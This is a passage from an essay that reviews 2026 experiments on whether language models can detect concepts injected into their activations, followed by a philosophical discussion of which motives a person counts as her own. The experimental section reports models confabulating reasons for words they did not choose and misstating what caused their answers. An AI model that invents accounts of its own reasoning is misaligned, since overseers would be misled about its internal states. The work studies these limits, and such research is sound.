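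Most trials still failed. When the injection was weak, the model usually answered that it detected nothing. Injecting "ocean" once produced the answer "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had plainly affected this answer, but the model did not report it. When the injection was too strong, the model stopped answering the question. Injecting "vegetables", for example, led it to write that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

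Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success with every type of word Lindsey tried, including countries and verbs. He did not test "forgiveness".

The model did much better when the prompt explained what to look for. Lindsey ran some trials without explaining the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the proportion of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested any recognition of the concept.

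Even the successful answers contain much that nobody has checked. After an injection of "algorithms", the model compared the effect to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment shows that the model detected an injection and identified the concept, but Lindsey accepts that the model may have made up the rest of its answer.

Lindsey also injected random patterns, which correspond to no known concept. At high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials and named apparently unrelated things, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". He suspects that the model made up the names but thinks it may have actually detected the injections.

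### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell their own words from words someone else wrote. A user can write part of a model's reply, and in the transcript those words look like the model's own.

He gave the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word it brought to mind. He then filled in the answer himself with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

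On other trials, he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared as its answer. Opus 4.1 then became more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In the other, which was about bread, it gave a bizarre explanation and then backed away from it.

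Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept made the model disown the word less often, and this reduction was larger than any from an unrelated concept. The matching concept had no similar effect when he injected it only during the later question about whether the answer was an accident.

If the model's answer depended only on the text, the injection should have made no difference, since "bread" is an equally odd response to a sentence about a clock either way. The model's answer seems to depend partly on whether the word fits the activations from just before it appeared. This would normally be a sensible check, because a word that the model produced itself will usually fit those activations, but the injection changes them so that "bread" fits too.

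Another of Lindsey's experiments makes it less likely that the injection garbled the sentence and led the model to process it as a sentence about bread. He injected an unrelated concept while the model processed a sentence. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could name the concept when he asked what word it was thinking about, and could copy the sentence word for word when he asked for that instead.

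The model was wrong about where its answer came from, because Lindsey had supplied it. But its claim to have meant the word had some basis, since a pattern for bread had been present beforehand. Participants in the choice blindness experiments also defended choices they had not made, but the experimenters had swapped a photograph without planting anything in their minds. Lindsey describes the model as confabulating its reason. "Confabulating" usually implies sincerity, and his experiment does not test whether a model can be sincere.

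In this experiment, injecting the concept worked best slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting it at the layer that had worked best when the model had to report an injected thought had little effect. Lindsey concludes that reporting a planted concept and accepting a word as intended rely on different mechanisms.

### Noticing without naming

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept, so we can't tell from the 20% success rate how closely these abilities are connected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured them separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Only Anthropic has access to Claude's activations, so they repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can inspect, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results depended heavily on which layer they used. The table gives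 the lowest and highest averages across layers, leaving out garbled and irrelevant answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the right concept | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When the models named the wrong concept, they rarely came close. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found no connection between the wrong guesses and the planted concepts, whereas one would expect near misses, such as "boat" for "ocean", if a model had partial access to the concept. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the planted concepts.

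"Apple" may be a kind of default answer for Qwen. When the researchers asked it to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, but when they asked it to pick a random word, the probability was only 2.4%. Llama seldom chose "apple" in either case. The researchers leave the full explanation open.

Lederman and Mahowald then looked for changes that would affect naming more than detection. In the usual set-up, the model replies "Ok" when the experimenter explains that he can inject thoughts. They replaced this reply with the name of the concept, so that the model appeared to have said, for example, "Bread" for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming an injected concept by up to 17.7 percentage points, but raised its detection rate by at most 11.4. When no concept was injected, the stray word never led either model to report an injection.

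In another experiment with Qwen, the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when the injection had been in one of the later layers, the concept came up much less in its answers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

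Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The injection also pushes the text towards the planted concept. If the push is strong enough, the concept appears in the answer; otherwise the model defaults to "apple". On this account, a correct name may arise in the same way as the word "love" in Lindsey's example. The detection could then meet his condition of metacognitive representation even though the name did not.

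There is some evidence against such a sharp division. Lederman and Mahowald discuss an experiment in which Theia Pearson-Vogel and others stopped the injection early and found that the model still carried enough information to pick the planted concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can remain in a model without being available to the process that detects the injection. That is possible, but the result shows that the concept can affect an answer even after the injection stops.

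Control questions suggest that some of Qwen's apparent detections came from a general tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether someone had injected a thought into a different model as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where it said yes more often about itself. Even at one of these, with a strong injection, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question.

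### How a "no" becomes a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of a model that produce these answers. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 500 concepts.

They found that the model's default answer is no. In the later layers, a set of components they call gates pushes the answer towards "No". Soon after an injection, a very large number of other components respond weakly to it, many of them only to particular kinds of concept. If their combined effect suppresses the gates enough, the model answers yes.

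To test this, the researchers planted concepts but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, and left it to name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced its success at this only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Gemma could therefore often name a concept whose presence it would otherwise have denied. This is the reverse of Qwen's typical error, and it is good evidence that detecting and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms. Detection worked best when the concept was planted in the middle layers, whereas naming improved towards the final layers.

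Some patterns might be detected only because they happen to push the model towards "yes", in which case reversing them should push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues tested this with pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, injecting the difference between their patterns first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3% of these pairs, both directions led to detection, which a single push towards "yes" cannot explain. They think such a push contributes to the results but doesn't fully account for them.

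The ability to detect an injected thought appears to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma's answers reported a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as on trials with one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability first appeared when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and was still absent after an earlier stage of training on example answers.

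Models may also register more injections than they report. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train one small, fixed addition to Gemma's activations. On 100 new concepts, it raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials where Qwen and Llama had answered "no" despite an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection, but the later layers suppressed the difference. A "no" from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that the model did not register the injection.

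### Tampering or an odd prompt

A model that detects something unusual may still be wrong about its source. In Lindsey's main experiment, the answer "someone has altered my activations" is correct on the same trials as "something here is unusual". To separate the two, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with a strange prompt and no injection. In the prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was somehow related to that concept.

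At first, the models could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B usually answered correctly when there was no intervention and detected a fair number of the injections, but they also classified strange prompts as injections. This may not be a serious mistake, because a strange prompt does change a model's activations indirectly and the models had no more suitable answer to choose.

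The researchers then added the option of saying that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose tampering with its activations disproportionately often. Qwen also failed to distinguish the two kinds of intervention and mostly said there had been none. Gemma 3 27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, but it too failed with three.

Singh and colleagues report that four open models frequently mistook the strange prompts for injections. The details varied a good deal, and Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention of any kind. The wording of the question also affected the results, but no model passed both the two-option test and the three-option test with the same wording.

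The researchers claim only that success on the simpler test does not show access to internal states. They do not conclude that these models lack introspection, and they think developers could probably train a model to tell the two interventions apart. Success on the harder test would not settle whether a model introspects either. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of the activations exceeds a threshold. The rule could reliably detect tampering without representing anything as a state of the model. Conversely, a system could represent its own states correctly but have no information about where they came from.

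They are more critical of another kind of test, in which a model has to predict labels that experimenters have derived from its own activations. In one version, the model reads short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and learns from examples which label goes with which. Success doesn't necessarily show that the model has access to its activations, because simple classifiers given only the words predicted the labels just as well. When the researchers derived the labels in a way unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label. Nisbett and Bellows used similar reasoning when they compared the women's reports about the job applicant with the guesses of outsiders. Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter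 has planted anything.

### Finding the altered word

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test to meet several of these objections. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". With ten possible labels, a general tendency to say yes could not produce the right label. The researchers scored only the first piece of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written.

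| Model | Found the altered word | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing at random among the ten words would find the altered one 10% of the time, so all three models did far better than chance, although they are much smaller than the two that Lederman and Mahowald used. The scores are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the models did badly with some of them. When the labels were digits in a jumbled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also used only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, so the results would probably be worse for concepts in general.

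Like Macar and colleagues, they found that separate components handle different parts of the answer. One group of components affects whether the model reports any change, and another, in a later layer, helps select the position. When the researchers combined the earlier group's state from a trial where they had altered one word with the later group's state from a trial where they had altered a different word, the model usually named the position that the later group indicated. When they reset the earlier group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later group still carried information about the position.

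Zou and colleagues disagree with Singh and colleagues, arguing that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it by an internal route without simply translating it into words. The disagreement is partly about how strictly to define "introspection". Zou and colleagues have a good case by Lindsey's conditions, but their experiments never required the models to report whether a change came from the text or from tampering.

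One of their controls does bear on the source. When they replaced one of the ten words with the concept and injected nothing, the models seldom picked that position. So the models were not just looking for a word that seemed out of place. But a single word in a list is a much milder intervention than a prompt that tells a model it is obsessed, and the control does not show that these models would have passed the test with three options.

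These experiments also don't show whether a model can identify the ordinary influences on its answers, such as a suggestion in the user's question. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work by Miles Turpin and others as evidence that a model's explanation can misstate what caused its answer. A model could be good at detecting injections, which don't occur in normal use, and still be poor at identifying ordinary influences.

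In the models that researchers have tested, noticing an oddity, naming it and knowing its source are separate abilities. A correct report of a planted concept is evidence of the first two at most. Nearly all the planted patterns represented single words, and Lindsey leaves the question of whether models can recognise a planted preference to future work. The nearest evidence concerns trained preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports that a model could choose according to a preference well before it could describe that preference accurately.

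## What makes a motive one's own or foreign

Lindsey knew which concept he had planted in Claude. Even if Mara knew as much about her wish to forgive Tom, including when it began and everything that caused it, she could still wonder whether the wish was hers.

A motive can seem foreign to the person who has it in at least three ways.

- *It seems to have another author.* Mara would be in this position if she believed that the broadcaster was thinking "I want to forgive him" inside her mind.
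- *It conflicts with her self-concept.* She thinks of herself as someone who does not forgive, so the wish seems out of character. Clinicians call such thoughts and urges ego-dystonic.
- *She rejects it on reflection.* She considers the wish and decides that it should have no influence on what she does.

People often slide from one of these to another, but each can occur alone. A smoker who wants to quit rejects his craving, but after twenty years it hardly surprises him. A woman who thinks of herself as timid may be delighted to discover that she wants to run for mayor. So far, Mara's wish is only out of character. She doesn't think anybody else is its author, and she hasn't yet decided whether to reject it.

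### Having a thought and being its author

Some people report having thoughts that are someone else's. Psychiatrists call this thought insertion and associate it mainly with schizophrenia. In a case C. S. Mellor published in 1970, a woman said that as she looked out at her garden, the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind. She said he used her mind as a screen and flashed his thoughts onto it.

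She denied that she was the one thinking the thoughts, but she agreed that they occurred in her own mind. She was not claiming to overhear what went on in Andrews's head. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a broad sense in which everything in a person's conscious life belongs to him, even thoughts that neuroscientists produce by stimulating his brain. The thoughts were hers in that sense, and she did not dispute this.

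G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham base a leading account of the delusion on this distinction in *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2000). They suggest that people normally experience a thought as their own doing when it makes sense given what they take themselves to believe and want. If it doesn't, they may experience it as something that merely happens in them. If the thought also seems intelligent, as though somebody meant something by it, they may conclude that somebody else is thinking it.

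This account seems to predict far too many cases of thought insertion. Many people have thoughts that clash with their self-concept, but hardly any of them suspect that the thoughts are someone else's. People with obsessions are often horrified by them but usually know that they come from their own minds. Stephens and Graham can reply that an obsession lacks the appearance of intelligence because it seems more like a hiccup than a remark. But Mara's thought was a well-formed sentence about what she was considering, and she took it to be her own even though it clashed with her self-concept. People with thought insertion must therefore differ in some further way.

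Mara can at least conclude that when a thought comes to her unbidden, this is no evidence that someone else produced it. She also doesn't necessarily endorse every thought she produces. She might compose an angry letter to Tom in her head and still reject the anger.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Philosophers who ask what makes a motive a person's own are mostly concerned with this matter of standing behind it. The modern debate began with Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

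1. People want to do things, such as take a drug or go home. These are first-order desires.
2. They also have desires about their desires. Someone may want to be rid of a craving, or want to feel more kindly than she does.
3. Sometimes a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. This is a second-order volition.
4. In forming such a volition, she takes sides among her desires. She identifies with one and withdraws from its rivals.
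5. So a desire is more truly her own when she wants it to be the one that moves her.

The third step is there because a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug so that he can understand it. The doctor may have no wish to take the drug, and might even arrange things so that he couldn't.

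Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates it, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win, so he can intelligibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The second has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and says that he has no stake in the struggle. The third is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He couldn't resist the drug either, but he has made the desire for it his own.

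Mara would resemble the addict who fights his craving if she wanted her anger to determine how she answers Tom but kept finding that her warmth had already determined it.

### Why a higher-order desire should speak for the agent

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised what is still the best-known objection, which is that a second-order volition is just another desire. If Mara wants to forgive Tom, and also wants not to be moved by that wish, she has two conflicting desires. It is unclear why the second should represent what she really wants just because it is about the first. She might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. She could appeal to a third-order desire to support the second-order one, but that would raise the same question.

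Frankfurt anticipated the regress, writing that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson replies that if this only means she refuses to go any higher, it is arbitrary. If the commitment itself makes the desire her own, the hierarchy is unnecessary, because she could commit herself to a course of action instead. That is also closer to how people usually deliberate. Mara is likely to begin by asking what it would be best to do about Tom, rather than which of her desires she would like to prevail.

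His own theory distinguishes what a person desires from what she values. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in acting this way, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would say make for a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. Together with her beliefs about the facts, they yield her judgments about what to do, all things considered. A motive that comes from these values is her own in a way that other motives are not.

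This also answers the question he put to Frankfurt. A person can reject some of her values only by relying on others, because if she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge anything. The same isn't true of her desires about desires.

Watson's account applies to the version of Mara who grew up with days of silence whenever she refused to make peace. He points out that upbringing can leave people with desires as independent of their judgment as hunger is. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, or be reluctant to divorce, while seeing no good reason to stay. Such feelings are easy to mistake for values because people express them in moral language. If Mara feels that "one ought to make it up" but on reflection sees no reason to, the feeling is not one of her values.

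She might still send Tom a friendly message to make the feeling stop. Watson allows that any desire can give a person this kind of reason, since an unsatisfied desire may be unpleasant and distracting. But it is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower or a tranquilliser would do that just as well.

The hardest cases for the theory are those in which people wholeheartedly do something they do not think best. A man may spend his savings on a motorbike and fully embrace the purchase, even though he judges it foolish. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that such cases count against his view. Watson's best reply is probably that the man does value freedom or fun, and that his stated list of values left out the less respectable ones. That may often be right, but if a defender can always revise the list to match what a person does, the theory no longer distinguishes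 values from strong desires.

Desires can distort the list too. Watson notes that a desire sometimes makes a person think its object worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. If Mara thinks well of forgiveness only while she feels the warmth, her approval is weak evidence that she values it.

### Being satisfied with a desire

Frankfurt replied to Watson twice. In his first reply, according to *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016), Frankfurt compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. A person who has added up a column of figures and has no reason to expect a different answer can stop checking without being arbitrary. In the same way, someone who finds no conflict among her attitudes to a desire can decide not to question it further.

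However, deciding in favour of a desire may not be enough to make it one's own. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, points out that a person can decide in favour of one desire over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Mara might side with making peace against staying angry, with staying angry against cutting Tom off, and with cutting him off against making peace. She would have made three decisions but still have no consistent position on which desire to side with.

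In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt explained identification in terms of satisfaction instead of decision. A person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with her attitude to it. Satisfaction is "a state of the entire psychic system", as Peeters quotes him, in which she has no tendency to change how things are with her. This stops the regress because satisfaction is not another desire or act that she would have to endorse.

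Identifying with a feeling need not involve approving of it. *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes people who accept some of their feelings gladly and others with weary resignation, and Frankfurt counts both as identifying with them. He thinks this acceptance is the default. People notice it mainly when it fails, as with an obsessional thought or a wild impulse to jump out of a window. His example of a rejected desire is a father's sudden wish to kill the son he loves. The father has the desire, but Frankfurt denies that he really wants to kill his son, or that the desire gives him even a weak reason to do it. The desire may still be a symptom of something in his unconscious, much as a spasm may be a symptom of a disease.

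But a person can lack any tendency to change because she is worn out, and it would be odd if exhaustion made a motive her own. Peeters argues that satisfaction is too passive to make a motive one's own, as Frankfurt wants it to. Frankfurt's best reply is that he had already required the lack of any urge to change to come from the person's understanding of her own state, and not from her having failed to look. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a later reappraisal, also holds that his critics often miss how much he was trying to explain what it is not to be passive about the things one cares about. Frankfurt's condition rules out someone who has never considered her feelings, but it is less clear that it rules out someone who has considered them, sees them accurately and is too tired to mind.

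It is also unclear whether rejecting a desire makes it any less one's own. Peeters reports David Velleman's argument about the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who acknowledged his love for his father but pushed away his hatred. Velleman thinks that pushing the hatred away made him ill, and pushing a desire away looks uncomfortably like what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt answered that the Rat Man had hidden his hatred from himself, whereas a person who rejects a desire in Frankfurt's sense knows she has it. This is a fair answer about what caused the illness, but it doesn't show that the hatred was not the man's own.

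### Remaining of two minds

Suppose that for ten years Mara wants both to forgive Tom and to go on holding the losses against him, and never settles the matter. In 1971 Frankfurt wrote that a severe unresolved conflict of this kind destroys someone as a person, because it either paralyses her or leaves her a bystander to her own actions. His later ideal of wholeheartedness is less strict, since it allows conflicting feelings as long as the person is settled about which side she is on.

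*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* rejects even this ideal, arguing that it makes ambivalence a defect of character. It instead proposes humility, which involves thinking of the self as multiple and precarious. Mara's case gives that proposal some appeal. Tom deceived her, and he was also her friend, so her anger and her warmth each respond to something true. If she disowned either, she would be calmer, but she might see him less accurately.

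She can decide about the contract without deciding which feeling is hers. She can turn Tom down, mean it, and remain ambivalent about him for the rest of her life. A defender of wholeheartedness can point out that she must either sign or not, and that she will do neither well if she keeps changing sides. But that is only a reason to decide what to do, and Frankfurt asks for much more than that.

### Huckleberry Finn

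Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) that a motive can be a person's own even though he disowns it. In their main example, from Mark Twain, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of his town and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds he can't do it. He tells them the man on his raft is white, then reproaches himself for being weak.

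Huck saw his kindness to Jim as a failing. He didn't value it, and he wanted to follow his conscience instead. The kindness therefore seems, on Watson's theory and Frankfurt's early one, to be no more Huck's own than the craving is the unwilling addict's own. Arpaly and Schroeder think this is plainly wrong, because Huck deserves credit for what he did and could hardly deserve credit for something like a muscle spasm.

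They conclude that what matters is how well a motive is integrated with the rest of the person. A motive is well integrated if it is deep, meaning it influences much of what the person notices, feels and does, and if it doesn't conflict with other equally deep motives. Huck's regard for Jim has grown over weeks of sharing food and talk, and it affects his behavior in many small ways. He can recite the principle about other people's property, but it has less influence on him.

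Frankfurt's later view fits Huck's case better than his early one. After the slave hunters leave, Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves to stop bothering about right and wrong. This looks like weary, resigned acceptance, which is all Frankfurt came to require for a motive to be one's own. But Huck has already lied to protect Jim by then, and it would be strange if his kindness became his own only when he gave up arguing with himself about it.

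Scanlon supports the same conclusion with less dramatic cases. He argues that when envious or cold people always behave well through an effort of will, their envy still matters to a moral assessment of them, even though they reject it. He also imagines a husband who never spontaneously thinks of how his plans will affect his wife, so he deliberately reminds himself. She may well appreciate the effort and still regret that he has to make it. Scanlon thinks her regret is reasonable, because what occurs to a person unprompted is part of what that person is like.

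An obvious objection is that a motive may affect every part of someone's life and still be foreign to her. If Mara's fear of silence has shaped her friendships, her marriage and how she treats waiters, it is certainly deep. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that depth is only half of their test, and that the fear may conflict with other things she cares about just as deeply, such as being honest with people. If it doesn't, they would say that she is a fearful person and that calling the fear foreign is wishful thinking. This seems right as an account of what she is like, but it's less convincing as an account of what she should take responsibility for keeping.

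The question of what makes a motive one's own may be two questions. Scanlon observes that philosophers ask what "belongs to" a person for at least two purposes: to decide what others can credit or criticize her for, and to say what makes an attitude part of who she is. He thinks Frankfurt moved over the years from the first purpose towards a concern with psychological health. Arpaly and Schroeder were writing about praise and blame, so they disagree with Frankfurt partly about what a theory of ownership is for.

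### How the motive got there

How a person acquired her motives plays no part in any of these theories. Frankfurt leaves this out on purpose. He holds that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whoever or whatever formed them, whereas Aristotle thought people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. In a footnote to his 1971 essay, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted. He says both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on the same light.

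Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a case designed to make this hard to accept. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and values her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires experts who secretly give Beth values like Ann's while she sleeps. Beth wakes up longing to work, thinks about this desire and wholeheartedly approves of it.

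Mele thinks Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own in a way that Beth's is not. Ann and Beth now have the same values, the same attitudes to them and the same satisfaction with them, so he concludes that the difference must lie in how they came by those values. In his view, the experts wronged Beth by bypassing her ability to assess and revise her own values, and by leaving her with new ones that she can't in practice give up.

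Defenders of Frankfurt deny the second premise. They can say that Beth was gravely wronged and is now, through no choice of her own, someone who loves philosophy. This is easier to believe ten years later, when she has written books and turned down other jobs, than on the morning after the manipulation. But if time makes the difference, then history matters, even if only the history after the manipulation.

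John Christman proposed a different historical test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Under this test, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that gave it to her, had she been paying attention to that process. She must be minimally rational and free of anything that stops her from reflecting properly when she judges this. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire now if she reflected on how it came about. Neither version requires her to have chosen the process, and most people could accept much of their upbringing.

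The new Beth might say that she doesn't mind what the dean did, since it gave her the work she loves. Christman would reply that her verdict doesn't count if the manipulation also produced it. His reply is reasonable in Beth's case, but parents shape both a child's desires and the standards by which she later judges her childhood, so it may be hard to find anyone whose verdict counts.

Mele has a better answer about childhood. Small children have little ability to assess their values, so their parents can't bypass it, and the children can usually revise what they learned once they grow up. He also requires only the absence of a bad history. Philosophers often discuss a person who comes into existence fully formed by a freak accident. On Mele's view, her values could still be her own even though she has no past.

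A historical theory of ownership does not imply that a bad history discredits a motive, since it might still be wise to act on a wish that somebody planted.

### Being unfree without being alienated

Garnett (2017), in *Agency and Inner Freedom*, argues against the tempting view that a person is unfree when a foreign motive moves her. He thinks this view is wrong on any theory of what makes a motive one's own. His example is Jane, an alcoholic who desperately wants to stay sober. People naturally say that her own craving makes her unfree.

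Someone who stays in a room with an open door because he wants to read is not a prisoner of that desire. So if the craving is just one of Jane's desires, it isn't yet clear why it should count as an obstacle to her. The usual answer is that the craving is foreign to the real Jane and stands in her way, which makes it an outside obstacle, like a locked door. This doesn't explain how her own desire could make Jane unfree, because the craving is hers only if "Jane" means everything that goes on in her, and then nothing obstructs her.

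He makes the same point about self-government. A city that can't stop its own fishermen from breaking a treaty has failed to govern itself, but if the fishermen were foreigners, it would only have failed to control them. Likewise, Jane's failure to control her craving is a failure to govern herself only because the craving is part of her.

Saying that the craving is mostly foreign doesn't help. Suppose it is 80% foreign to Jane, so that her drinking is only 20% her own activity. Garnett compares her to one of five people pushing a car, who contributes a fifth of the effort. The other four don't control that person's share, and he or she may be entirely free in contributing it.

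His own suggestion covers cases of outside control. If someone hypnotises him into wanting to eat a lemon, he eats it under that person's control. The hypnotist is external to him, but the desire may be wholly his.

A defender of the usual view could say that a person is divided when she has an urge that frustrates the part of her she endorses, and that inner unfreedom means nothing more than this. That may describe Jane's predicament fairly, but it supports Garnett's main point, because it makes the craving part of the person whose freedom is in question. Mara can therefore guard against her pull towards Tom without first proving that it is foreign.

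### Two versions of Mara's wish

The theories disagree about Mara only when her story has more detail. In one version, she has made peace with most of the people who hurt her, including her brother, but she regards this as weakness. She rejects her wish to forgive Tom, sees nothing good in it and wants to act on her anger instead. In the other version, the wish comes from her childhood fear of silence. She has never thought about where it came from, but she is content with it and considers making peace good.

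| What makes the wish her own | She often forgives but rejects this wish | Fear gave her the wish, and she is content with it |
|---|---|---|
| She wants it to move her (Frankfurt, 1971) | Not hers | Hers, if she wants it to decide what she does |
| She is satisfied with having it (Frankfurt, later) | Not hers, unless she resigns herself to it | Hers, if she has considered it at all |
| It comes from her values (Watson) | Not hers | Hers only if she wants peace because she values it, and not just from fear |
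| It fits her as a whole (Arpaly and Schroeder) | Hers | Hers, if nothing equally deep opposes it |
| She would accept how it arose (Christman) | Not hers on his later test, since she is alienated from it | Depends on how she would react to learning its history |
| Nobody bypassed her judgment to give it to her (Mele) | Nothing in its history makes it foreign | Probably hers, if she could revise it as an adult |

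Mara, as first described in this report, fits neither version. Her wish has surprised her, and she has not yet done anything about it. On Frankfurt's later view, acceptance is the default, so the wish is hers unless she rejects it. On Watson's view, she has to work out whether she thinks forgiving Tom is worthwhile. For Arpaly and Schroeder, her surprise matters very little, and she would do better to look at how she has treated people.

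### Where people place the true self

Most of these arguments appeal to a reader's sense that a craving is not really the addict's, or that Huck's kindness really is his. Experiments suggest that this sense may depend on the reader's own moral judgments, a factor the theories don't mention. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more inclined to say a behaviour reflected someone's true self when they thought it morally good. People with different moral values also had different views about which behaviour showed the true self. The effect did not depend on whether the behaviour came from a person's feelings or from her beliefs.

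In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) uses this to challenge Frankfurt's kind of example. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people say the craving is not part of her true self. Now suppose instead that heroin repels Sandra, but she wishes it didn't because all her friends use it. She rejects her revulsion just as she rejected the craving, yet people tend to count the revulsion as part of her true self. Knobe concludes that the craving seemed foreign because heroin is bad for her, not because she rejected the craving.

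To remove the moral element, Knobe describes a student torn between two subjects. She stays up at night reading about one, but whenever she thinks about it, she concludes that she ought to study the other and wishes she wanted to. Knobe says most people see the urge as part of her true self, rather than the desire she endorses on reflection. He gives no figures for this case in the piece, so it deserves less weight than a published experiment. Another obvious explanation, which has little to do with urges as such, is that a subject that keeps someone up at night seems to matter to her. This is roughly what Arpaly and Schroeder mean by depth.

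Frankfurt could reply that he was explaining what it is to stand behind a desire, and that it doesn't matter what most people call a true self. That protects his theory, but he loses the support he seemed to get from the unwilling addict, whose craving nearly everyone thinks is bad. Arpaly and Schroeder have the same problem, since Huck's kindness may strike readers as his own partly because they are glad he saved Jim. A fairer test of their theory would compare someone who can't bring himself to be as cruel as he thinks he should be with someone who can't bring himself to be as kind as he thinks he should be.

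Mara's friends are likely to make the same mistake. One who admires forgiveness will tell her that the wish is the real Mara coming out, and one who thinks Tom is a crook will tell her that she isn't herself. Each may be giving an opinion about forgiving Tom. Mara can check her own judgment by imagining that a wish to ruin him had come to her just as suddenly and with as much basis in her past. If she would dismiss that wish as "not me" but welcomes this one, she is probably judging which wish is better, and she still has to find out whether either is hers.

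## How a self-concept affects which goals an agent counts as its own

Mara judges her wish partly by what she thinks of herself, whereas her friends judge it partly by what they think of forgiveness. She believes she is someone who does not forgive. This belief affects which of her motives she questions, because a motive that fits it seems to need no explanation. It can also change the motives themselves, since a person who concludes she wants something tends to start acting as though she does.

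### Which motives people question

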